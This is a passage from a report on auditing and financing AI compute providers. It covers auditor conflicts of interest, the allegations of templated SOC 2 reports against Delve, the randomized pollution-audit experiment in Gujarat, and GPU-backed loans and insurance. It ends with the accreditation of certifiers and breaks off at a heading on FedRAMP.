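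Liability is a weak check on auditors when losses are hard to trace. Even a tenant that discovered the theft of its model weights would have to connect the theft to a particular fault and show that the auditor should have found it. It is easier to act against a provider that lies about a certificate. Hindustan Times' *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million to resolve case* (2026) reports that the provider's former chief executive, rather than an auditor, paid to resolve accusations of falsifying a certificate for Tier IV, the top grade of data center reliability.

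Professional rules also require accountants to be independent of their clients and to use their own judgement. Software companies that act as intermediaries between the auditor and the client have put pressure on these rules.

### "Fast and easy" reports

Dozens of software companies sell tools that collect the evidence for a SOC 2 examination. The tools can save a lot of work because an auditor can pull records directly from a client's systems instead of asking for screenshots. Most of these companies are not accounting firms and cannot sign the report, so some refer their customers to firms that can.

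In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned that some of these companies promise results in weeks or even hours, which pressures auditors to cut corners. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described template reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". The quoted accountants' argument about incentives is sound, although they compete with the cheap, fast firms and so have a commercial reason to complain.

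Referrals make the usual conflict of interest worse. An auditor that gets 200 clients a year from one software company could lose all of them by being strict, rather than just one client's fee. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists heavy dependence on one company's referrals as a threat to independence. It also warns about deadlines set by the software company and about packages in which that company sets the audit fee. If safeguards can't reduce a serious threat, the auditor is supposed to turn down the work, but the auditor makes that judgement itself, with its own income at stake.

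IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests that buyers ask how many clients an auditor has each year. The answer gives a rough test of whether the auditor has enough time to do the work. For example, if a firm with ten examiners signs 1,000 reports a year, each report gets about two and a half working days of one person's time.

### The allegations against Delve

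Delve is a start-up that sells this kind of compliance software. In March 2026, after it had raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, an anonymous group of former customers accused it of fraud. The accusations, published in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), were based on a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, with links to hundreds of customers' draft reports.

DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of them. Of these reports, 259 were Type II, which cover a period of time. According to all 259, the auditor could not test four particular controls because nothing had happened that required their use. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had a security incident, a significant change of staff or a departing customer during the period covered.

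DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its own systems. It alleges that Delve wrote these conclusions and that audit firms signed them without checking. It says more than 99% of Delve's recent customers went to two firms, which advertised US offices but operated from India. DeepDelver claims that a director of one of these firms offered it both a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for less than $2,000.

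Delve denies the allegations. It says it supplies software and templates, that customers can choose their own auditors, and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. "We have never signed an audit report," the company stated, according to a timeline by Infinity Compliance. In April, Delve said its own investigation had found a breach by a malicious actor posing as a customer. A breach would explain how some information got out, but it would not show whether the audits were genuine.

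Templates could explain much of the shared wording, since companies with similar systems often use the same descriptions of their controls, but they explain the identical test results less well. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be less than one in 500,000. Some of the companies may have been too new to have many customers, which would make the result less surprising. DeepDelver compared several drafts with the published versions and reports that the only difference was the auditor's signature, though Delve could argue that auditors were free to make changes.

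An anonymous group made these allegations, which were still unproven in May, according to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026). No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he benefits from doubts about SOC 2.

Delve faced commercial consequences sooner. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory, and Delve later confirmed that their relationship had ended. Several customers announced they were moving to Delve's rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

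Delve also faces a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reported that the suit names both Delve and Berrie AI, a company whose compliance Delve had certified. A court would have to decide whether a compliance company owes anything to people who never bought its services.

The accountants' institute has since changed how it checks SOC 2 work. Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which outside accountants examine a sample of their files. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new advice for reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines. They should compare several SOC 2 files, often about five. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor did not adapt them to each client, the work fails to meet professional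 standards. This change is sensible because a copied report can look good when read on its own.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment by the audited company affects audits comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

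The system still worked badly. Factories in the comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the required readings. If DeepDelver's account of a $2,000 package is accurate, it is similarly unclear how much work that price could cover.

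The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
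- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. La Nación's *Una lección para estimular auditorías honestas* describes one set of results in which auditors reported 73% of readings just under the limit, while repeat tests found only 18% there and 59% above it.

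Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from a better choice of auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

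The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. With repeat tests alone, factories would still have reason to prefer lenient auditors, and with higher fees alone, auditors could keep the extra money without doing more work. Some weaker evidence, not from a randomized comparison, suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. In January 2015, the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking for the state's audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

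### Which websites sought trust seals

Gujarat's factories were required to have audits. When certification is voluntary, it may also appeal most to the companies that customers have most reason to distrust.

Websites display privacy and trust seals to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) checked sites with these seals against independent data on website safety. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average.

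An unknown or dishonest website gains much more from a trust seal than a well-known site that visitors already trust. If the issuer barely checks applicants, the seal attracts dishonest sites. The same could happen with a new badge for "secure AI compute", since a neocloud with a poor record would gain more from it than CoreWeave would.

The effect is probably weaker for SOC 2, because many business customers require a report and good providers need one as much as bad providers do. Compute customers also tend to know more about security than the average website visitor. The danger is greater with new, voluntary certificates that no major customer requires yet.

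### How compute differs from factory pollution

In Gujarat, a second engineer could visit the same chimney and repeat the measurement. Some properties of a cluster are just as easy to measure again, including network speed, software versions and whether one tenant can see another's machines. But a re-tester can't observe past custody, such as who opened a server last March, and would have to examine the original records, which may be incomplete or false.

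A shortage of experts also limits random assignment. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and enough had spare capacity that more volunteered than the researchers needed. Far fewer firms are likely to understand both GPU clusters and attacks on TEEs. If only four can do the work, and two of them already advise the provider or its competitors, only two are left to choose between. Those two would also have to check each other's work, and each might avoid criticising a firm that will soon check its own.

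Adding inspectors creates a secrecy risk that the factories didn't have, because each one could copy a customer's data or learn how to get into the building. For some tests, inspectors can avoid this risk by renting machines like any other tenant. Other checks could run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that reveals only the result, as AFTUNE does when checking for model substitution.

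Signed machine evidence could make parts of the problem easier to solve than in Gujarat, because an auditor can invent a pollution reading but not a chip's signature. Checking signed reports also takes so little work that a second verifier could re-check all of them, rather than 20% as in Gujarat. But a lenient auditor can still choose a lenient policy, and if someone extracts the chip's key and forges a report, both verifiers will accept it.

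Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, but no regulator has comparable power over ordinary compute providers, so the penalty would have to come from contracts. For example, a contract could let a tenant leave without a fee if the provider failed a re-test.

### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

Assigning auditors at random is the most direct remedy for providers shopping for a lenient one. A group of lenders or large tenants could keep a list of qualified firms and randomly pick one for each provider. Making providers change auditors every few years would be easier but probably less effective. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same factory, and they still competed to be hired by the next one.

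Assignment also requires a fee that covers the work and that the provider cannot reduce or withhold. Providers could pay into a common fund, but they would have to agree on how to share the cost. For example, the fund might cover ten clusters of 1,024 GPUs and ten of 64, with audits priced as in the invented example in the previous section. If each provider paid for its own audits, the cost would be about 2 cents per GPU-hour for the large clusters and 32 cents for the small ones. A single rate for everyone would have to be 3.8 cents. This would make audits affordable for small neoclouds, but large ones would pay almost twice as much as they would alone, and would probably not join unless lenders or important customers required it.

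### Surprise re-tests

A re-test raises the chance of exposure. In the example at the start of this section, if the chance of exposure were 20%, the loss needed to deter the audit firm would fall from $2.5 million to $250,000. Repeating a fifth of the on-site audits would add about 0.4 cents per GPU-hour to a large cluster's audit cost of 2 cents.

The benefit of re-checking depends on how many reports the auditor signs. If a firm files 20 false reports and an inspector has a 20% chance of re-checking each one, the inspector has a 99% chance of catching at least one. With only three false reports, the chance is about 49%. A specialist that audits a few very large clusters would therefore need more frequent re-checks than a firm with hundreds of small clients.

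The re-test also has to be unannounced. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so factories could run their pollution controls for the day, but the engineers who repeated the readings came without warning. A data center that requires visitors to register a week ahead would get the same warning the factories got from auditors. Inspectors who need to enter the building could instead get clearance for a whole year without giving a date.

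Re-tests seem to be the most practical remedy to start with, because a large customer can demand them without changing how the whole market pays for audits. The customer should choose the re-tester, since the provider could otherwise pick a lenient one, as it can with auditors.

### Buyer-paid audits

A tenant that pays for the audit can dismiss an auditor who misses things. Credit ratings provide some evidence that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

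The main obstacle to tenant-funded audits is that every tenant benefits, including those that don't pay. Suppose an audit costs $183,600 a year and is worth $15,000 a year to each of a provider's 20 tenants. It would be worth $300,000 to them together, but no single tenant would pay for it alone. An AI developer that rents a whole building does not have this problem. Smaller tenants could split the bill, although each would prefer to let the others pay and then ask to see the report.

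Buyers may not want bad news either. DeepDelver says that quite a few of its large customers didn't look at its SOC 2 report and just ticked an internal box. A tenant that has promised its own customers "audited infrastructure" may prefer a clean report to an accurate one. Having the buyer pay the auditor helps only if the buyer would lose money by relying on a wrong report.

### Published failures

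Publishing audit failures would make reputation a stronger check on auditors. A tenant usually sees one report at a time, and the accusations against Delve emerged only because someone could read hundreds side by side. Relying parties could send their reports to a trusted service that compares the text and test results, which would provide part of this benefit while keeping the reports confidential.

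Details of an unfixed security flaw should stay private for a while, as with SemiAnalysis's 90-day limit. The name of an auditor that failed a re-test can be published sooner, since an attacker would learn little from it about which server to try. The certifier should also publish withdrawn and expired certificates, because a provider that expects to fail could otherwise leave the scheme quietly and keep showing customers its old certificate.

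## Insurance and lending that depend on verified compute

A lender that takes GPUs as security for a loan, or an insurer that guarantees their value, loses its own money if it relies on a wrong report. Both should therefore demand more of a report than a tenant who only needs one to meet a compliance requirement. The sums are large. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) puts CoreWeave's GPU-backed debt at $18.8 billion.

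### Five risks and the cover for each

Insurance against one of these risks rarely pays for another. The table gives typical terms, but individual policies differ, especially the newer ones.

| Risk | Cover and sellers | What triggers payment | What it normally leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs lose value | Residual-value insurance, from Arbol and start-ups such as Forward Compute and American Compute | The GPUs, or a price index, are below an agreed value on an agreed date | Damage and poor maintenance |
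| The borrower defaults | Credit insurance, or a warranty from Barker that Munich Re reinsures | The borrower defaults and the chips sell for too little to repay the debt | Fraud by the lender, and losses above the agreed limit |
| Outage or missed delivery | Outage cover from AIG, and construction-ban cover from Arbol | A cloud service is down for longer than an agreed time, or a government halts building | Short outages, slow service and causes the policy does not name |
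| Theft of data or weights | Cyber insurance, from many general insurers | The customer discovers a breach | War, and the value of stolen intellectual property |
| Physical damage | Property and equipment insurance, from many general insurers | A fire, flood or sudden breakdown | Wear, and falling market prices |

Property and cyber insurance are well established. A cyber policy typically pays to investigate a breach, restore systems and answer lawsuits. An AI developer whose model weights leaked could therefore recover the cost of the investigation, but probably not the cost of training the model.

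Much of the other cover is new. AIG's outage policy, developed with Parametrix, dates from August 2026 (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). It is parametric, meaning it pays when a measurement passes an agreed threshold, and the customer does not have to prove the size of the loss. In October, Arbol introduced a parametric policy against government bans on data center construction (Evans, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for gov-imposed data center construction moratoriums*), which Claims Journal's *Insurer Rolls Out Policy to Protect Data Centers Against Growing Backlash* (2026) links to growing public opposition. Arbol's parametric cover for GPU residual value followed on November 19 (Willard, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*). Insurers have also begun to cover breaches of contract caused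 by power or cooling failures, according to 卜 in *英伟达接触保险公司，为AI芯片融资分担风险*.

Barker's warranty, by contrast, pays only after a default. Musselwhite (2026) reported in March that the warranty would cover new loans from USD.AI, a blockchain-based lending network. Under the terms in *USD.AI & Barker Launch Insured GPU Loan Coverage*, Barker values the chips, the network lends at most 80% of that value, and the warranty guarantees the same 80%. If Barker valued the chips at $10 million, the network could lend up to $8 million. If the borrower defaulted on an $8 million loan and the chips sold for $5 million, the warranty would pay the missing $3 million. Munich Re would ultimately pay if Barker's valuation was too high, whereas a rating firm normally owes a lender nothing if its grade is wrong.

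### Why lenders look at the customer first

Most lenders protect themselves by asking who has agreed to rent the GPUs. According to Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral*, interest rates on CoreWeave's loans range from 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points above a benchmark, even though the borrower and the chips are the same. Most of the difference reflects the creditworthiness of CoreWeave's customers and the length of their contracts.

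The $2.6 billion loan at 5.5 points closed in August 2026. It runs for about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). In the loan's final two years, repayment will depend on what customers will pay to rent ageing GPUs.

Lenders have little data for estimating this. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* notes that most rental deals are private and that no active derivatives market shows what GPUs may be worth later. SemiAnalysis sells a price index, so it benefits from the shortage of data, but the futures contracts described earlier are too new to have ended that shortage.

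Lenders compensate by lending less than the chips appear to be worth. *The GPU Risk No One is Managing* (Friedman) puts the usual deduction at 40% to 50%. CoreWeave's lenders also write the GPUs down to zero in equal steps over six years, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Writing down an AI server's value in equal yearly steps may be too slow. Colliander (2026), in *Nvidia vill skjuta över AI-risken på försäkringsbolagen*, describes a forthcoming study by the valuation firm Barkr AI. The study values a server with eight H100s at about $320,000 today, roughly its price when new. If the supply of computing catches up with demand, the server would keep about two thirds of its value after one year and be worth about $30,000 after six. This is close to losing a third of the remaining value every year, which would leave about $95,000 after three years. Equal steps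 down to zero over six years would leave $160,000 at that point.

Credit became harder to get in October. Yields on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that lenders now want borrowers to have a source of repayment that does not depend on the price of computing. Few neoclouds have one, so insurance could help them considerably.

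### NVIDIA's talks with insurers

On September 29, 2026, the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA had talked to insurers about sharing the risk of loans backed by its chips (summarised in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips*). One idea was insurance that would protect a lender if a neocloud defaulted and its chips sold for less than the debt. NVIDIA was working on one possible structure with Howden Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal.

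The newspaper's insurance correspondent, Lee Harris, said many large insurers had already reached their limit for exposure to AI companies. They reached it because the amounts involved are so large. Recamara (2026), in *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*, cites a McKinsey estimate that global spending on data centers could reach around $7 trillion by 2030. NVIDIA has considered bringing in groups of insurers, hedge funds and asset managers, or letting insurers pass some of the risk to hedge funds. 卜 warns that this would make it harder to see who would bear the losses in a crisis.

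According to Dina, NVIDIA has given one or more insurers figures on the depreciation of its chips and forecasts of what computing will be worth. Insurers need such data because the chips have so little history. But NVIDIA wants the loans to go ahead, and it decides when to release the new chips that make older ones less valuable, so an insurer should want a second estimate from someone who doesn't sell chips.

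In August, NVIDIA announced a plan with large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers' computing, and said that some deals might include a residual-value guarantee of no more than 25%. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters story in Gulf Times, reports that some lenders asked NVIDIA for higher guarantees because they doubted that the chips would work as long-term collateral. NVIDIA says its most specialised chips can earn revenue for a decade.

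No agreement between NVIDIA and an insurer appears to have followed by early December, and NVIDIA still carries much of the risk that it would like insurers to take. In November, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief and interim chief executive, clarified the terms of its $105 billion guarantee for a data center campus for OpenAI in Ohio. It will apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Parekh cites a tally by The Information that put NVIDIA's guarantees and other commitments to new data centers at up to $164.5 billion as of its July quarter.

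### Serial numbers and working condition

In June 2025, a group of lenders obtained the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs owned by the AI developer xAI, if xAI defaulted on a $5 billion debt. They could then rent it out until they had recovered their money. The lenders could use a list of serial numbers to identify the machines they had a claim on. Hardware attestation could confirm that the chips were genuine, and a shared register of chip identities could show that nobody had pledged them to another lender, but neither would show how much rent the cluster could earn.

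That depends on its working condition. McNulty puts the failure rate of data center GPUs at about 9% a year, based on a long training run at Meta. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would lose about 50 a day. If the repair staff left when the borrower defaulted, about 4,400 GPUs would have failed three months later. This is only 2% of the total, but if each server holds eight GPUs and failures are random, about one server in six would contain a broken GPU.

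Some faults are also hard to see. A damaged GPU can return wrong answers without crashing, so a training run may finish normally and produce a bad model. Operations staff learn which racks overheat in summer and which cooling loops are unreliable, but according to McNulty they write none of this down.

NVIDIA has compared its chips to aircraft, another expensive asset financed with complex loans. Aircraft lenders can rely on certified appraisers, standard maintenance logs and a resale market that goes back to the 1970s. The nearest equivalent for a cluster would be regular performance tests, plus error logs and repair records that the borrower could not alter.

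A lender needs to know about the building too. Operators rarely move an installed rack, mainly because of the power it needs, and the loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale do not allow the borrower to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, as Cape Fear Advisors reports. Feeley expects most of the recoverable value in a failed neocloud to be in its powered sites and grid connections. So before lending to a neocloud that leases its building, the lender should get the landlord's agreement to keep the machines running after a default.

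### A residual-value policy in figures

Suppose a neocloud buys 128 servers with 1,024 GPUs and still owes $16 million after three years. A residual-value policy would pay the difference if the GPUs were worth less than the debt then. These figures are invented, but the middle price is close to what Barkr's oversupply scenario would give for 128 H100 servers.

| Market after three years | Resale price | Probability | Payout | Probability × payout |
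|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $20 million | 50% | None | None |
| Weak | $13 million | 35% | $3 million | $1.05 million |
| Glut | $6 million | 15% | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected loss | | | | $2.55 million |

The insurer would have to charge at least $2.55 million, or 16% of the loan balance, before adding anything for its costs and profit.

Cover that pays only after a default should be much cheaper, but the insurer can easily underestimate its cost because borrowers tend to default when their chips are worth least. Suppose the neocloud has a 2% chance of defaulting in a strong market, 10% in a weak one and 40% in a glut, when its rental income collapses. The expected loss is then 0.35 × 0.10 × $3 million + 0.15 × 0.40 × $10 million, or about $705,000. An insurer that multiplied the average default rate, 10.5%, by $2.55 million would get only $268,000.

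### How much verified data would change the estimate

The prices above are for a well-maintained cluster that can stay in its building. The next table shows how much any one problem with the cluster lowers its resale price. Each reduction is the same in all three markets.

| Cluster | Reduction in price | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| Good condition, normal use, can stay in its building | None | $2.55 million |
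| Use: ran hot at full load for three years | $1 million | $3.05 million |
| Location: the buyer must move it | $2 million | $3.55 million |
| Condition: many unrepaired faults | $4 million | $4.55 million |

Suppose an insurer with no data assumes a 40% chance that the cluster is good and a 20% chance of each problem. Its expected payout is $3.25 million. If the owner can prove that the cluster is good, that figure falls by $700,000.

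Four on-site audits a year would use up most of the saving. In the earlier invented example, they cost $183,600 a year for a cluster of this size, or about $551,000 over three years. Automated records of temperature, errors and repairs would be much cheaper, so an insurer would probably start with those and send an inspector to only some sites.

Even perfect data would remove only about a fifth of the expected payout. The remaining $2.55 million depends entirely on the market price, which verification cannot affect. SemiAnalysis's measure of H100 spot rents fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to Feeley, but SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* then reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices as demand for AI surged in 2026. Barkr argues in its report that resale prices are steadier than rents and have not followed them so far. This is somewhat reassuring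 for lenders, but Barkr's data come from years when GPUs were mostly scarce, and the danger for an insurer is that resale prices fall in a glut.

A neocloud could use futures to hedge part of the risk that the price of computing falls, or pass it to an insurer, but someone would still bear the loss.

### Bad clusters and careless owners

Adverse selection means that the customers most likely to claim are also the most eager to buy. Suppose the insurer in the example charges everyone $3.25 million. Owners of good clusters would pay $700,000 more than their expected payout, and some would go without insurance. If they all left, the average expected payout for the remaining clusters would be about $3.7 million, so the insurer would have to raise its price. This is the lemons problem again, with the insurer in the buyer's position. Lenders can limit adverse selection by requiring every borrower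 to insure.

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care. Once the market price is below $16 million, the insurer bears all further losses in the cluster's value caused by neglect. An owner who expects a glut might stop replacing faulty parts months before the policy pays out. Insurers usually respond by making the owner bear part of the loss and by requiring a minimum standard of maintenance, which they then have to check.

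If a parametric policy follows a price index, a badly run cluster or a careless owner doesn't change the payout, so the insurer hardly needs to inspect anything. But if the index falls by 30% and a neglected cluster loses 60% of its value, the policy covers only half of the loss. Parametric cover therefore moves the need to verify the cluster's condition from the insurer to the lender.

### When one flaw hits every insured site

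Insurers can normally rely on customers having losses at different times. For example, an insurer might cover 200 data centers against data theft, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $60 million in one year is less than 0.5%.

Suppose instead that all 200 sites use a processor with the same flaw, and that there is a 1% chance each year that attackers exploit it everywhere. The insurer still pays $20 million a year on average, but now it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other, which would bankrupt it if it had set aside only $60 million.

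Attacks that need a device inside each server are slow to spread, but a software attack on a trusted execution environment could reach many providers before they installed a fix. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a similarly widespread failure in July 2024, when it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Residual values are correlated in the same way. An insurer with 100 policies like the one in the example would expect to pay $255 million, but a glut, which has a 15% chance in the example, would cost it $1 billion. Selling more policies does not spread this risk, because every cluster faces the same market.

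An insurer can reduce its exposure to correlated losses by limiting how much it covers on any one chip model, capping its total payout for a single event, or buying reinsurance. A payout cap leaves customers without full cover in the event they most fear. Verified data helps modestly by showing the insurer which chips and firmware its customers use, and therefore how many would be exposed to a new flaw. The insurer also has to avoid adding a new source of correlation, because if every site depends on the same verifier, one wrong reference value could make all of their reports wrong at once.

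### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers pay for losses, so they have a reason to prevent them. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can therefore do some of a regulator's work by charging careless customers more, requiring precautions and refusing to cover the worst risks. A neocloud that needed insurance to get a loan would have to meet the insurer's standards, even if no government required it to.

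Cyber insurance has been sold for more than 20 years, and its record of improving customers' security is mixed. For much of that time, insurers relied heavily on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. When ransomware claims surged around 2020, insurers raised their prices sharply, and many began to require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. This probably improved security at many companies. As losses eased and insurers competed harder for business, prices fell and customers could more easily shop around.

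A US court case from 2022 shows the trouble with questionnaires. The insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had said that it used multi-factor authentication for important access, but Travelers found that it used this only to protect the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, so Travelers avoided the claim, but checking the manufacturer's answer before selling the policy might have prevented the attack.

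Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers seldom regulate as well as the theory suggests. Prevention is often a poor investment for an insurer. If it pays to find out which precautions work, its competitors can copy them, and customers it has made safer can move to a cheaper insurer the next year. Excluding a risk from the policy costs far less than trying to prevent it.

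Supporters of AI insurance reply that insurers can do better if they inspect customers before selling them cover. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang propose combining insurance with standards and audits, so that the insurer relying on an audit pays if the audit misses something. They founded a company that insures AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the idea, but it has worked in other industries. Fire insurers supported the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, and US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars.

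Compute is easier for an insurer to check than the companies that cyber insurers usually cover, because a server can produce signed evidence every minute and the insurer doesn't have to trust a questionnaire. Insurers close to their limit for AI exposure can also be selective, as cyber insurers could be when ransomware losses were high. They may become less strict if hedge funds supply more money and insurers start competing for customers.

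A larger obstacle is that insurers and lenders have little reason to prevent losses they don't bear. *If AI Compute Is an Investable Asset, AI Agency Must Become Insurable* (Keith, 2026) lists the underwriting criteria for NVIDIA's financing platforms as customer quality, demand, utilisation, cash flow and residual value, with no mention of security. A residual-value insurer would want good repair records, but the theft of a tenant's weights does not make the GPUs worth less. Cyber insurers do care about break-ins, but they usually exclude the value of what was stolen. Lenders and insurers are therefore likely to press neoclouds on maintenance and uptime long before they press them on protecting model weights.

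## Who accredits, supervises and removes the verifiers

If lenders and insurers do not press neoclouds to protect model weights, tenants will depend on auditors, certifiers and chip makers' verifiers to do so. Somebody then has to check that those firms do their work. Auditors and certifiers have long had supervisors of some kind, but the companies that judge hardware attestation evidence have almost none.

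### The chain above a certificate

Suppose a neocloud holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. ISO and IEC wrote the standard but don't certify anyone. A certifier audited the neocloud and issued the certificate. An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, assessed the certifier. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements so that a certificate from one country counts in others. EU law allows only one national accreditation body per member state. Several compete in the United States, so an American certifier can choose its supervisor.

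The neocloud pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body, so each assessor is paid by the party it assesses. This conflict of interest is probably milder for the accreditation body, because it has many certifiers as clients and can do without any one of them, while a certifier that loses its accreditation may lose most of its business.

A certifier can legally issue an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without being accredited, and the certificate may look much the same as an accredited one, so a tenant should look for the accreditation body's mark and check that the accreditation is current. SOC 2 reports are outside this accreditation system. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets their criteria, US states license the accountants who issue them, and other accountants review those accountants' work.

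The ISO/IEC 17000 series has separate rules for each kind of body. Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation bodies may not sell certification or consulting. They must examine a certifier's files and watch its auditors at work with a client.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers of management systems to define what their auditors must know for each type of client and to check that they know it. A certifier may not sell consulting on such systems, and the person who decides whether to issue a certificate cannot have taken part in the audit. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1, makes very cheap audits harder to justify by setting audit times according to the number of staff, starting at about five days for the smallest companies.

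ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspectors, who examine a particular thing and give a professional judgement on it. A firm that opened servers to look for interposers would probably seek accreditation under this standard. A2LA, another American accreditation body, applies it to the firms that assess cloud services for the US government.

These rules require a certifier to be competent in information security management, but not specifically in GPU clusters. An accredited certifier may never have seen a rack of 72 GPUs or checked how a key service handles hardware attestation evidence. An accreditation body could add a specialist scheme for this work, as A2LA has done for government cloud services, but it would need assessors who understand the technology.

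### Four systems compared

The table compares four systems of supervision. Accountants supervise each other's SOC 2 work through peer review. FedRAMP, the US government programme described earlier, supervises its own assessors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, inspects the auditors of listed companies. Browser makers supervise certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, by deciding which ones to trust.

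| | Peer review | FedRAMP | PCAOB | Browser makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A state licence and enrolment in the programme | A year in A2LA's inspection programme, accreditation, then FedRAMP's approval | Registration with the board | An outside audit and an application to each browser maker |
| Conflict rules | The profession's independence rules | No assessing a service within two years of advising on it | No consulting of many kinds for audit clients; a new lead partner every five years | Few; the authority pays its own auditor |
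| Re-inspection | Every three years | Every year, and in full every two years | Every year for the largest firms, every three years for others | A yearly audit, and public logs that anyone can search |
| Sanctions | Extra reviews, expulsion, possible loss of licence | A public warning, then revocation; a second revocation is permanent | Fines, suspensions and bans | Removal from the browser |
| Liability to people who were misled | Uncertain for anyone but the client | The rules provide no compensation | Investors can sue under securities law | Authorities usually limit it by contract |

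### Accountants who choose their own reviewers

A firm under peer review chooses its own reviewer, and AICPA (2026) offers guidance on what to ask the candidates. A lenient auditor could therefore look for a lenient reviewer, much as a provider can look for a lenient auditor. To address this, AICPA has some of the reviewers checked, and it counted 177 such checks in 2024 by the organisations that administer peer review.

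In a May 2026 alert, AICPA advised reviewers to compare several SOC 2 files. Journal of Accountancy explains that if a firm has copied its reports, the reviewer will probably classify the copies as "nonconforming", which makes a bad review more likely. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work. AICPA also planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients before the reviews began. But AICPA's *Reviewer alert* (2025) carries a notice that the Peer Review Board has not approved its contents and that they are not formal guidance. If this also applies to the May alert, reviewers may be free to ignore it.

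Comparing five files can expose copying but is much less likely to find occasional bad work. If one audit in 20 is bad, a reviewer who picks five at random has a 77% chance of missing all the bad ones. None of the follow-up actions the journal mentions would warn the customers who relied on a faulty report.

### FedRAMP's written rules

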